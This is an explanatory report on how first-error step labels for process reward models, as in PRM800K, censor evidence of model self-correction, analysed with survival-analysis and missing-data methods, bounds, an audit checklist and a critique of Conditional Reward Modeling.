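# What Truncating Feedback at the First Error Hides about AI Self-Correction

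## How first-error labels are made and what they leave out

Large language models usually write out their working on a hard problem before they give an answer. A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of this working. A step is a unit, such as a line or a short paragraph, that a reader can judge right or wrong. The PRM takes in the problem and the steps so far and returns the probability that the latest step is correct. Developers use these scores to pick the best of many solutions to the same problem, and as rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

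Training a PRM requires labelled solutions. Outcome labels are the easiest to produce because they record only whether the final answer is right, which a computer can check against a key. But they do not show where a mistake occurred, and a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is still labelled correct. Step labels reduce both problems, but a person or a strong model has to read the working. To limit that work, many labelling schemes let the reader stop at the first wrong step.

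The steps after the first error then go unjudged, though the model sometimes repairs its mistake in them. Self-correction is the general term for such repair. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) distinguishes extrinsic self-correction, where a checking program, a tool or a prompt triggers the revision, from intrinsic self-correction, where the model revises its reasoning partway through a response without outside help. Step labels are relevant mainly to the intrinsic kind.

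Backtracking is narrower, because the model must explicitly give up a line of reasoning and resume from an earlier point. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses a working test that counts an admission of error, a deliberate restart, or a change of strategy partway through. It does not count a comparison of two valid routes or a "however" that admits no error. A model can backtrack from sound reasoning, and it can also correct a wrong number without saying so. Recovery, which is what matters for a PRM, is a return to sound reasoning after an error, whether the model corrects the error or starts a new approach.

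### How OpenAI labelled PRM800K

The best-known collection of step labels is PRM800K, released by OpenAI in 2023 and described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a version of GPT-4 to write solutions one step per line, sampled its solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, and gave them to human labellers. After filtering, the dataset holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

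Labellers rated each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, so the negative rating covers true statements that are unreasonable at that point or too hard to check, as well as false ones. The neutral rating let the researchers put off deciding how to treat ambiguous steps, which they could later count as positive or negative. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one approach.

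In phase 1 of the labelling, which supplied about 5% of the labels, people rated several alternative next steps at each point, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one. If every candidate was negative, the labeller could write a step by hand. This process was slow, the alternatives were repetitive, and some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that made no progress. For phase 2, the researchers generated whole solutions in advance, mostly showed labellers convincing ones with wrong answers, and ended the task at the first negative step. The data file records this ending as "found_error" in the finish_reason field. The other values are "solution", for a labeller who reached a correct answer, "bad_problem" and "give_up". Neither phase's labels cover the steps a model takes after its own mistake.

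In one phase 2 record, for example, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, which is 40,000. In the third of its sixteen steps, the model factorises 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, which is 320,000, and the labeller rated that step negative. The file keeps the text of the remaining thirteen steps but has no ratings for them, though eleven are true. The model goes on to factorise 20! correctly and uses the wrong factorisation of 200,000 again only in the last two steps, making its answer wrong.

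Labellers did some more work after finding an error. xlinker1, a blogger who quotes the phase 2 instructions, says they rated the progress made so far, judged machine-written explanations of the mistake and rated possible next steps. The record above therefore includes ratings for four alternatives to the faulty third step, but these ratings don't show what happened in the rest of the solution the model actually wrote.

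Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. First, they wanted a clean comparison between step labels and outcome labels. Both kinds show that every step of a correct solution is right and that an incorrect solution contains a mistake, but step labels also give the mistake's location. Labels beyond the first mistake, they remark, would have given process supervision "an even greater information advantage". Second, where no answer key exists, the two kinds of label take about the same human effort, because a person checking whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway. MATH has an answer key, but they expected more complex domains to lack one.

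Both are good reasons for that experiment, but neither shows that the later steps are useless for training a PRM. The remark about information suggests that they are useful. A developer who trains on PRM800K today inherits a cutoff chosen to make the experiment's comparison fair.

### One solution under three conventions

Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 + 13 makes a slip in step 3, builds on it in step 4, notices it in step 5, then repairs it and reaches the right answer. This is a recovered solution. An outcome label would record only "right". The table shows the same eight steps labelled under the three conventions for step labels.

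| Step | What the model writes | First-error labels | Later-steps-negative labels | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan: multiply 17 by 24, then add 13 | right | right | right |
| 2 | Split 17 × 24 into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 | right | right | right |
| 3 | The two products are 340 and 58 (the second should be 68) | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | So 17 × 24 is 398 | no label | wrong | wrong |
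| 5 | Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 58 | no label | wrong | right |
| 6 | So 17 × 24 is 408 | no label | wrong | right |
| 7 | Add 13 to 408 | no label | wrong | right |
| 8 | The answer is 421 | no label | wrong | right |

First-error labels cover the steps up to and including the first wrong one. Later-steps-negative labels mark that step and every step after it as wrong. Full labels give a separate judgment of each step. The last two conventions differ on steps 5 to 8, the half of the solution in which the model recovers.

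A second model might write the same first four steps but never notice the slip, add 13 to 398 and answer 411. Its first-error labels would be the same as those in the table (right, right, wrong), so we couldn't tell from the labels which model caught its mistake.

Statisticians call an observation censored when follow-up ends before the event of interest has been seen or ruled out. For example, a medical study may close while some patients are still well, so nobody learns whether they later relapse. With first-error labels, the event is recovery, and follow-up ends at the step where recovery first becomes possible. This is a severe case of censoring because first-error labels record no recoveries, no matter how many labels are collected, whereas a medical study with a fixed closing date still records the early relapses.

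The convention of labelling every step after the first error as incorrect is older than PRM800K. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) used it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The researchers showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. They then labelled every earlier step correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The paper defines a major mistake as a step that contains incorrect information, or one after which a solver cannot reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". This definition allows for a model that undoes its mistake, but the steps in which it does so are still labelled incorrect.

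Those labels are still accurate if each is read as describing the whole solution up to that step. Uesato and colleagues define the label as whether the steps so far are correct, and in the worked example the answer stays "no" from step 3 onward because the 58 in that step remains part of the solution. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) makes this explicit by attaching each label to a prefix, meaning the solution from its start up to a given step. Once a prefix contains a logical error, every longer prefix contains it too. The paper considers the correctness of individual later steps "ill-defined" because they inherit the error. On this reading, every entry in the table's fourth column is true, but the entry beside step 6 is false if taken as a judgment of step 6 alone.

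Some labeling methods mark every step after the first error as wrong. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on synthetic arithmetic problems. A program found the first mistake in each solution and gave a negative label to that segment and every segment after it. In the paper's example, a later segment sets a quantity equal to 2, exactly as the problem states, but still gets a negative label. The annotation program Potato uses the same convention. In the default mode of its *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)* feature, the annotator clicks on the first incorrect step and the software fills in the other labels.

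PRM training data is still usually defined by first-error labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes such a dataset as a set of solutions, each paired with the position of its first wrong step, and explains in a footnote that the meaning of correctness may become ambiguous after that point. ProcessBench, a widely used benchmark for error-finding, also stops at the first error. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), it requires a model to name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. A PRM can therefore get a perfect score without having to judge a correction.

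Labels that cover every step are rarer. *AutoPRM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) breaks each problem into subquestions and compares every intermediate answer with a reference answer, so each step after an error gets its own label. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had a language model label 1.7 million samples under rules that count a step as correct if it repairs an earlier mistake or starts a sound new approach.

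First-error and later-steps-negative labels hold the same information, since both follow from the position of the first error. A short script can convert either into the other, but producing full labels requires someone to go back and read the rest of the solution.

Many datasets use a program instead of human readers to label steps. The program takes a partial solution, samples several rollouts from it (complete continuations written by a model) and judges the latest step by how many of them reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that this can mark a wrong step as correct, because a rollout may succeed by repairing it. In the worked example, a good model that continues from step 3 may well notice the 58 and still arrive at 421, which would count in step 3's favour. The paper's remedy is to have a language model look for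 rollouts that succeeded by explicitly revising the step, and to count those as failures for that step.

### How often models correct themselves

The unlabelled steps probably held little useful information when researchers adopted these conventions. Yang, He and colleagues argue that models which wrote short solutions could not reflect on their work, so the steps after a mistake were likely to be wrong too. A PRM therefore only had to distinguish reasoning that stayed right from reasoning that went wrong. They assume that these models could not recover from mistakes and do not measure it, and PRM800K cannot be used to test the assumption because nobody rated the steps after the first error.

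Figures from Uesato and colleagues put an upper limit on how often solutions recovered from a wrong step to reach the correct answer. For each of ten systems, they had people check solutions with correct final answers for wrong steps. Depending on the system, 3.4% to 19.8% of these solutions contained at least one, and the share was below 6% for six of the ten. That share includes any solutions that recovered, along with those that reached the right answer by luck. The limit is approximate because raters often disagreed about whether a solution with the right answer contained a mistake, but recovery cannot have been common.

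Developers then began training reasoning models to write much longer working. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent one. Words that suggest revision are common in this working. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang and colleagues counted words such as "rethink" and "reconsider" and found an average of 2.5 per solution on GSM8K and 12.0 on AIME 2024, a hard competition paper on which solutions averaged about 26 steps. But these words don't always mark a correction, and studies that look for actual corrections find far fewer.

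In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and located every point where a model reached a candidate final answer. They defined a reflection as the text between one candidate and the next. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. Everything after the first candidate made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

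This is strong evidence that reasoning models seldom overturn a finished answer, but weaker evidence about recovery in general. The method of Kang and colleagues does not count slips that the model repairs on its way to a first answer, or detours that it abandons early. In the worked example, the first candidate answer is 421, which is correct, so the method would register no correction at all. Kang and colleagues found that training on solutions with more reflections mainly improved the first answer, so the model may do useful work before that point.

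d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked inside the working itself. They had GPT-4o search more than a million solutions, most of them from small Qwen and Llama models, for an explicit change of strategy, and it found one in 6.31% of them. Solutions with such a shift were usually less accurate. For the smallest model on mathematics problems, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without, and a gap of about 8 points remained after they allowed for differences between problems. It would be rash to conclude that turning back does harm. A model has most reason to change course when it has already gone wrong, and the fair comparison would be with equally troubled solutions in which it pressed on. When the researchers themselves prompted the same model to reconsider, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Their detector also needs explicit cues, so it misses silent repairs, as they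 acknowledge.

Some of models' checking achieves almost nothing. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined what two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, wrote after giving an initial answer. In this phase, QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

More recent models do better, though unevenly. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters encode a word or phrase. They compared the first answer in each model's visible working with its last. The models corrected between 3.1% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 22.8% (Qwen 3.8 Max) of their wrong first answers. These percentages look much higher than the 2% of Kang and colleagues partly because *AhaPro* divides by wrong first answers, while *First Try Matters* divides by all reflections, most of which follow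 an answer that needed no correcting. Wrong answers are the better denominator for deciding whether to label the steps after an error.

Models seem to reconsider less often on mathematics problems than on rebus puzzles. Guo and colleagues also counted what they call Aha moments, shifts in which a model reinterprets the evidence or changes its candidate answer. They found 0.53 per rebus puzzle, 0.32 per AIME 2024 problem and 0.03 per problem on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Some of the counts may be too low, because the visible working of the two OpenAI models averaged no more than 154 characters per puzzle.

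The same study splits recovery into noticing and repairing, which turn out to be quite separate abilities. Qwen 3.7 Plus explicitly detected a conflict in its own reasoning in 77.8% of its solutions but revised effectively in fewer than half of those. Qwen 3.8 Max detected conflicts in 38.0% of its solutions and revised effectively in 67.3% of those. In the worked example, noticing and repairing are steps 5 and 6, which both come after a first-error labeller has stopped reading.

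## Working out what a dataset did not observe

Before training on step labels, or trusting a PRM that someone else trained on them, a developer should find out what the labels could have recorded. Medical researchers have a similar problem when nobody records a patient's later health, and their methods also apply to written solutions.

### Censoring in patients and in solutions

*Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* (Zabor, Pennell and Patil, 2026) describes six imaginary cancer patients. Patient A is still well when the study closes, and the researchers lose touch with patient B before then. Patients C and D die. The cancer returns in patients E and F, and E later dies. The researchers know only that A and B were still well when last checked, so both cases are censored. These cases are still informative because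 they show that each patient stayed well for at least that long.

Whether a case is censored depends on the event. Patient C died with no recorded relapse, so C's death counts as an event in a study of survival, but C is censored in a study of relapse. Each event also needs its own date for the end of follow-up. Zabor and colleagues describe the common mistake of using the date a patient was last known to be alive as the date the patient was last known to be free of relapse. Unless a scan was clear on that day, the cancer may already have returned, so this mistake makes the results look too good.

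For a solution, time is counted in steps instead of months, and when the event is the first error, the count starts at the beginning of the solution. The standard record of a case, given in *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Wang, Li and Reddy, 2017), is the time observed and an indicator that is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if the case is censored. The earlier worked example, with its slip in step 3, becomes (3, 1), a fully observed event. An error-free solution of eight steps becomes (8, 0), censored at its end. *Survival Analysis Part I* lists three causes of censoring: the study closes, the patient drops out of contact, or a different event makes follow-up impossible. The third cause fits here, because a finished solution has no steps left in which to go wrong. First-error labels are therefore a good record of first errors.

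Labels that stop at the first error contain no record of recovery. Zabor and colleagues insist that follow-up begin when every case is at risk of the event and has not yet had it. For recovery, that moment is the first wrong step, where the labeller stops, so the worked example and the solution that answered 411 both become (0, 0). With full labels, the worked example would become (2, 1), because the model catches its error two steps after making it, and the labels for the other solution would continue to its last step.

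A recovery rate is the number of recoveries divided by the number of observed steps in which a recovery could have happened. With first-error labels, both numbers are zero, so the rate is undefined. A script that reports it as 0% implies that models never recover, although the dataset contains no evidence either way.

Some cancer trials have nearly the same gap as a dataset that keeps the final answer of a flawed solution but no labels after the error. *The role of the estimand framework in the analysis of patient-reported outcomes* examines a trial in which patients answered a questionnaire every three weeks during treatment. When treatment stopped, usually because the disease had progressed, they filled in one last questionnaire, and after that the researchers tracked only survival.

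The unobserved period may not resemble the observed one. *Patient Experience Captured by Quality-of-Life Measurement in Oncology Clinical Trials* found that only 1 of 74 quality-of-life studies in metastatic or incurable cancer kept measuring until the end of life. Across all the cancers it covered, 56.7% of studies that measured quality of life during treatment reported an improvement, compared with 20% of those that continued measuring it until death. Studies that continued until death are rare and may differ in other ways, so the length of follow-up may not explain the whole gap.

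### Solutions that labellers never saw

Censoring cuts short the record of a solution in the dataset, while selection keeps whole solutions out. Statisticians call this kind of selection truncation, but this report uses that word only for cutting labels short. A developer can undo censoring by paying someone to read the rest of a solution, but needs different solutions to undo selection.

PRM800K has both problems. In each of the ten rounds of phase 2 labelling, OpenAI sampled several solutions per problem, ranked them with its best PRM so far, and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. It then retrained the PRM. Lightman and colleagues reasoned that a highly rated solution with a wrong answer must contain a step that the PRM had scored incorrectly, so labelling it would improve the PRM more than labelling an obvious failure. In a smaller experiment, they estimated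 that this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

But a recovered solution has a right answer, so this filter rejects it. The exceptions are solutions that the researchers added by hand and those whose answers the automatic grader misjudged. Only 13.2% of phase 2 solutions end correctly, compared with 85.1% in phase 1. Even the 13.2% may include no recovered solutions, because a labeller who followed the rules would have stopped labelling a recovered solution at its error, before reaching the correct answer.

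If OpenAI now paid people to label the rest of every phase 2 solution, that would remove the censoring. But the recovery rate in those labels would still be a poor estimate of how often the model that wrote the solutions recovers from its errors. Nearly all of these solutions have wrong answers, so almost any recovery in them was followed by another error, and recoveries that led to a correct answer would still be mostly missing.

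Phase 1 has a different gap because the model never had to write the step after an error. The data has plenty of errors, since only 58.6% of its labelled steps are correct, but a solution could continue only from a positive step or, when no candidate was positive, from a neutral one. Phase 2 records keep the unlabelled remainder of each solution, which someone could still label. For phase 1, a developer would have to sample new continuations from the wrong steps.

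Routine data cleaning can also remove some kinds of solutions more than others. OpenAI collected labels on 101,599 solutions and trained on about 75,000, after discarding quality-control labels and any from tasks that the labeller could not complete. If labellers gave up more often on solutions that were hard to follow, the training set has too few of those. OpenAI also released a separate set of solutions to test problems, leaving out any that had not reached an answer within 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Correcting a mistake takes extra text, so a limit like this may remove more solutions with corrected mistakes than solutions with no mistakes.

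### Missing at random but never observed

Statisticians have standard methods for filling gaps in data, and most of them assume that the data are missing at random. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, define this as a condition on every possible pattern of gaps. Once we know the observed values, the probability of the pattern must not depend on the missing ones. If L stands for all the labels a solution would receive under full labelling, L_obs for the ones we have, and R for the pattern of gaps, the condition is

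P(R = r | L) = P(R = r | L_obs) for every pattern r.

The term "missing at random" is misleading because the gaps can be entirely systematic. Under first-error labelling, a labeller stops after step 5 if steps 1 to 4 are right and step 5 is wrong, and all five labels are in the file. The labeller would have stopped there whatever labels steps 6 to 10 would have received, so the later labels are missing at random by design. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) distinguishes Rubin's original 1976 definition, which concerns only the data actually collected, from a stronger one that covers every dataset the process might have produced. The stopping rule satisfies both. A labeller who quits because the steps ahead look too hard would break the condition, since the stop would then depend on labels nobody recorded.

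The standard methods also need positivity, which means that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. Zhang and Daniels (2026), in *A case study of causal mediation using Bayesian nonparametrics and semiparametric corrections*, state the missing-at-random and positivity assumptions separately for a weight-loss trial in which 121 participants had no final weight on record. Under the first, they assume that among participants with the same treatment, attendance and starting characteristics, the chance of a complete record does not depend on the unrecorded weights. Under the second, they assume that every such group has a chance of complete records above some fixed minimum. Without positivity, they explain, the full data cannot be recovered even if the weights are missing at random, because there are no similar participants from whom to fill the gaps. *On Inverse Probability Weighting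 for Nonmonotone Missing at Random Data* (2014) also treats a minimum chance of a complete record as necessary.

With first-error labels, steps after the first error have no chance of being labelled. To estimate whether step 6 is right after a wrong step 5, we would need step 6 labels from other solutions with a wrong step 5, but every labelled sixth step comes from a solution whose first five steps were right. A statistical package can still fill in the missing labels, but its estimates of what happens after a mistake will be based on solutions that had not yet made one.

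*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* separates chance failures of positivity, in which a possible combination happens not to appear in the data, from deterministic ones, in which the combination cannot occur. Its example of a deterministic failure is that people born without a uterus cannot have a hysterectomy. A larger sample may fill a chance gap. The gap in first-error labels is deterministic because of the labelling rule, so more data collected under that rule will not fill it, but the developer can change the rule.

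The new rule could have labellers read a random one in twenty flawed solutions to the end. The labels would then meet both conditions. If labellers instead read on whenever the rest of a solution looked promising, the file would contain labels after errors, but the missing labels would no longer be missing at random. Promising solutions probably recover more often than others, so the estimated recovery rate would be too high.

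### Putting bounds on the missing labels

A developer who has only first-error labels can work out how much the missing labels could matter. Suppose a dataset has 100 solutions of 10 steps each. Forty are error-free, and the other sixty have their first error at step 5. The error-free solutions supply 400 right labels, and the flawed ones supply 240 right labels and 60 wrong ones. The remaining 300 steps have no label, so the share of steps we count as right depends on how we treat them.

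| Treatment of the 300 unlabelled steps | Calculation | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 640 ÷ 700 | 91% |
| Count them all as wrong | 640 ÷ 1,000 | 64% |
| Count them all as right | 940 ÷ 1,000 | 94% |

If we assume nothing about the missing labels, the accuracy could be anywhere from 64% to 94%. The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of analysis for surveys and medical studies. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, shows that without such assumptions, the gap between the two bounds equals the share of outcomes that are missing, which here is 30%. A sample of 100,000 similar solutions would leave the gap just as wide, because the same share of labels would be missing.

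The 91% figure lies within the bounds, but it is correct only if about 274 of the 300 unlabelled steps are right, the same rate as for labelled steps. Manski also calls this assumption "missing at random", but he uses the term in a stricter sense, in which the gaps are unrelated to the outcomes. The stopping rule doesn't justify that assumption, because it creates gaps only after errors, where we should expect more wrong steps than usual. The 64% figure assumes that all 300 unlabelled steps are wrong. Someone who reads each later-steps-negative label as a judgment of a single step would also get 64%.

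The greatest-common-factor record from *PRM800K* shows how far off such a figure can be. Counting its 13 unrated steps as wrong leaves 2 correct steps out of 16, an accuracy of 12.5%. Eleven of the unrated steps are actually correct, and counting them as such raises the accuracy to about 81%. OpenAI chose this single record to illustrate the file format, so it doesn't show how large the error typically is.

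Checking final answers can narrow the bounds with almost no extra work. Suppose 12 of the 60 flawed solutions end with the right answer and 48 with a wrong one, and that a labeller would judge each last step by the answer it gives. We then know 12 more right steps and 48 more wrong ones, which leaves 240 unknown. The bounds narrow to 65.2% and 89.2%, which rules out the 91% figure.

The same answers limit how many solutions could have recovered. First-error labels alone allow any number from 0 to 60. A recovered solution must reach the right answer, and only 12 did, so at most 12 recovered. The number could still be 0 if all 12 reached the answer by luck. More solutions may have returned to sound reasoning and then gone wrong again, but the final answers don't show how many.

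In real data the missing share can be larger than in this example. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, analysed 3,000 solutions with wrong answers that a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote during reinforcement learning. On average, the part before the first error made up 34% of the steps, and in 12% of the solutions the first step was already wrong. If that part were 34% in the 100-solution example instead of 40%, the number of unlabelled steps would rise from 300 to 336 and the lower bound would fall from 64% to about 60%.

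The 34% is probably an underestimate because a PRM located the errors and tended to flag them too early. Liu and colleagues compared the PRM with OpenAI's o1 on about 300 of the solutions. Both marked the same step as the first error in 60.3% of cases, while the PRM marked an earlier step in 25.0% and a later one in 9.3%. On ProcessBench, the PRM was early in 25.0% of cases and late in 7.3%. Even allowing for this bias, most of the text in these failed solutions probably came after the first error.

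*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) also found early errors in a wider range of models, with a pronounced peak in first errors at steps 3 to 5 across 14 models. Yang and colleagues found that solutions on AIME 2024 averaged about 26 steps. In a solution of 26 steps, an error at step 5 would leave the last 21 without a label.

### An audit checklist

Zabor and colleagues provide a table of decisions for medical researchers to make before extracting data. A similar list for step labels might look like this.

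- Name the event you care about and the step at which a solution first becomes at risk of it. For recovery, that is the first wrong step.
- For each solution, note the last step that someone actually judged, which may come well before the last step of the text.
- Find out why labelling stopped. An error, a finished solution and a labeller who gave up need different treatment.
- Count the labels on steps that come after a first error. If there are none, the data cannot give a recovery rate, however large the file.
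- Check whether the file keeps the unlabelled steps and the final answer. If the steps are gone, or the model never wrote them, you will need new samples.
- List every filter that a solution had to pass before it reached a labeller, including its final answer, PRM score and length, and ask whether a recovered solution would have passed.
- Calculate step accuracy twice, with the missing labels all wrong and then all right, before quoting a single figure.

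## Training on first-error labels without misreading them

Ordinary PRM training handles first-error labels correctly, so developers can keep using them. People go wrong when they treat the labels, or the scores of a PRM trained on them, as evidence about whether a model recovers from its errors.

### A PRM is already a hazard model

Survival analysis describes the time until an event, here the first error, with two linked quantities. The hazard h(t) is the probability that the first error occurs at step t, given that none has occurred before. The survival probability S(t) is the probability that no error has occurred up to and including step t. To get through step t without an error, a solution has to avoid one at every step on the way, so

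S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

These quantities give the probability of any sequence of first-error labels. If the first error is at step z, the probability is S(z − 1) × h(z), because the solution avoids an error for z − 1 steps and then makes one. For an error-free solution of T steps, it is S(T).

The simplest hazard model uses the same h for every step. The earlier example of 100 ten-step solutions has 640 right labels and 60 wrong ones, so the probability of all these labels is h^60 × (1 − h)^640. As a function of h, this is the likelihood, and it is largest at h = 60/700, or 8.6%. With that hazard, about 41% of ten-step solutions would be error-free, close to the 40% in the example. Dividing the 60 errors by all 1,000 steps would give 6%, which is too low because 300 of those steps came after an error and could not have contained a first error.

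A PRM does the same job with a separate hazard for each step, which it works out from the text. Its score is the probability that the latest step is correct, or 1 − h(t). Developers usually train it by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. Suppose a PRM scores the first three steps of the 17 × 24 + 13 solution at 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30. The labels are right, right and wrong, and the model gave the third label a probability of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The total penalty is

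−log 0.98 − log 0.95 − log 0.70 = 0.43.

The hazard model gives the same three labels a probability of 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.65, and −log 0.65 is also 0.43. The summed cross-entropy and the negative log-likelihood always agree, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Minimising cross-entropy up to the first error therefore maximises the likelihood of a discrete-time hazard model, so it is a sound way to train a model to predict first errors.

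Lightman and colleagues fitted such a model, though they didn't call it one, when they trained their PRM to maximise the log-likelihood of labels that stop at the first error. Their neutral rating causes no problem here because they counted neutral steps as correct, so the probabilities of a positive and a neutral rating add up to 1 − h(t).

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) work through the statistician's version of the calculation in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. They ran AI agents through a 20-step game 84,540 times. At each step an agent could take a small reward, which ended the game, or wait for a larger one. They fitted the hazard of taking the reward by logistic regression on step-by-step data, and treated agents that waited to the end as censored. A PRM replaces the regression with a neural network that reads the solution. The game has no counterpart to recovery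 because it ends when the agent takes the reward, while a solution continues after its first error.

Two details of the training code can break the equivalence. The code must leave steps after the first error out of the penalty, because labelling them "wrong" trains a different model. It must also sum the penalties over all labelled steps. If it averages within each solution first, a label in a solution with an early error counts for more than a label in an error-free one. In the 100-solution example, that would raise the constant hazard from 8.6% to 12%.

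Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to compare whole solutions. By the formula for S(t), this product estimates the chance that no error has occurred. In the worked example, the product after step 3 is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.28. No later score can exceed 1, so the product cannot rise when the model corrects its error. The product is also hard to interpret after step 3, because h(t) has no meaning once an error has occurred and the PRM was not trained on labels for steps after the first error.

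Using the product of the step scores instead of the lowest step score made little difference in their own test. From 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the lowest score. They also note that the product slightly favours solutions with fewer steps.

### Conditional Reward Modeling

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) builds the hazard explicitly into a reward model, using a method called Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). The event is entry into a "wrong state", from which the solution "can no longer yield the correct answer". The model reads the problem and the first t steps and outputs h(t), the probability that step t enters the wrong state given that no earlier step did. Multiplying the values of 1 − h for steps 1 through t gives S(t), the probability that the solution has not entered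 the wrong state by step t. For a full solution of T steps, S(T) is the estimated probability that the final answer is right.

The wrong state is permanent by definition, so a solution that reaches the right answer never entered it, even if the solution contains mistakes. A solution with a wrong answer must have entered it at some step z. The training loss is the sum of three terms.

| Loss term | Solutions it applies to | Formula | What it does |
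|---|---|---|---|
| L_S | Right final answer | −log S(T) | Lowers the hazard at every step |
| L_W | Wrong final answer | −log(1 − S(T)) | Raises the chance of a wrong state somewhere |
| L_z | Wrong final answer | −log(S(z − 1) × h(z)) | Places the wrong state at step z |

When z is known, the standard likelihood of a failed solution needs only L_z. Entering the wrong state at step z already implies entering it by step T, so adding L_W counts the same fact twice. If all sixty flawed solutions in the 100-solution example had wrong answers, adding L_W would raise the best constant hazard from 8.6% to 12.4% and lower the implied share of error-free solutions from 41% to 27%, when the true share is 40%. The distortion shrinks as the model gets better at recognising errors in the text, because both terms approach zero when the model is certain and correct. L_W alone is the right term when a solution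 has a wrong answer and nobody has located its first error.

CRM also has a different target for a mistake that the model later repairs. In the worked example, a first-error label marks step 3 as wrong, but the final answer, 421, is right, so L_S pushes the hazard at step 3 towards zero. For the solution that makes the same slip and answers 411, L_z pushes that hazard towards one. Given many such pairs and the standard likelihood, h(3) would settle at the share of solutions that never recover from the slip. This is a useful forecast at step 3, but S(t) cannot rise, so the score stays at or below its step-3 value even after the model writes out the correction.

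For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues turn the hazard into a reward for each step. They use potential-based reward shaping, a method that rewards each change in some measure of progress without altering which behaviour is best overall. Their measure is log S(t), so the reward for step t is

log S(t) − log S(t − 1) = log(1 − h(t)).

The rewards add up to log S(T), and none is positive. A step with no hazard gets a reward of 0, and a step with a hazard of 0.70 gets −1.2. A correction cannot offset this loss, although reflective phrases became more common when Zhang and colleagues trained a model with this reward.

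Their main test was best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to each problem and the reward model picks one. They trained CRM and four other reward models on Math-Shepherd, a dataset whose step labels come from rollouts, starting from two base models. The other four include the outcome reward model (ORM), which predicts only whether the final answer is right, PQM, which learns to rank the steps within a solution, and IPRM, which derives step rewards from outcome labels. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with N = 128 on GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH500.

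| Reward model | GSM-Plus, Qwen2.5-3B | GSM-Plus, Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 65.7 | 66.6 | 49.2 | 45.6 |
| Ordinary PRM | 66.7 | 68.9 | 54.6 | 47.6 |
| PQM | 68.0 | 67.2 | 55.8 | 48.4 |
| IPRM | 66.2 | 63.7 | 53.0 | 45.8 |
| CRM | 68.7 | 68.5 | 56.6 | 50.6 |

CRM comes first in three of the four columns, but its leads on MATH500 are 4 and 11 problems out of 500. With N = 8 and the Qwen model, the ordinary PRM scored higher on MATH500, 54.2% to 53.0%. The comparison also changes two things at once, since CRM scored a solution by the product S(T) while the ordinary PRM, PQM and IPRM used the lowest step score.

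Zhang and colleagues credit the gains to conditioning each step on the steps before it, and say that most PRMs score steps in isolation. This is doubtful for a PRM trained on first-error labels, because it also takes all the earlier steps as input and its score is the same conditional probability, 1 − h(t). A fairer test would multiply the scores of a PRM trained only up to the first error and compare the result with CRM.

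CRM led by more when it guided the writing of solutions. In beam search, where a program repeatedly extends the most promising partial solutions, it reached 64.1% on MATH500 against 61.1% for the best rival, with reward models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and N = 100. In reinforcement learning without access to correct answers, the model trained with CRM scored 77.8% on MATH500, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary PRM and 72.0% for PQM. Using 1 − h(t) as the reward instead of log(1 − h(t)) cut the score to 71.4%.

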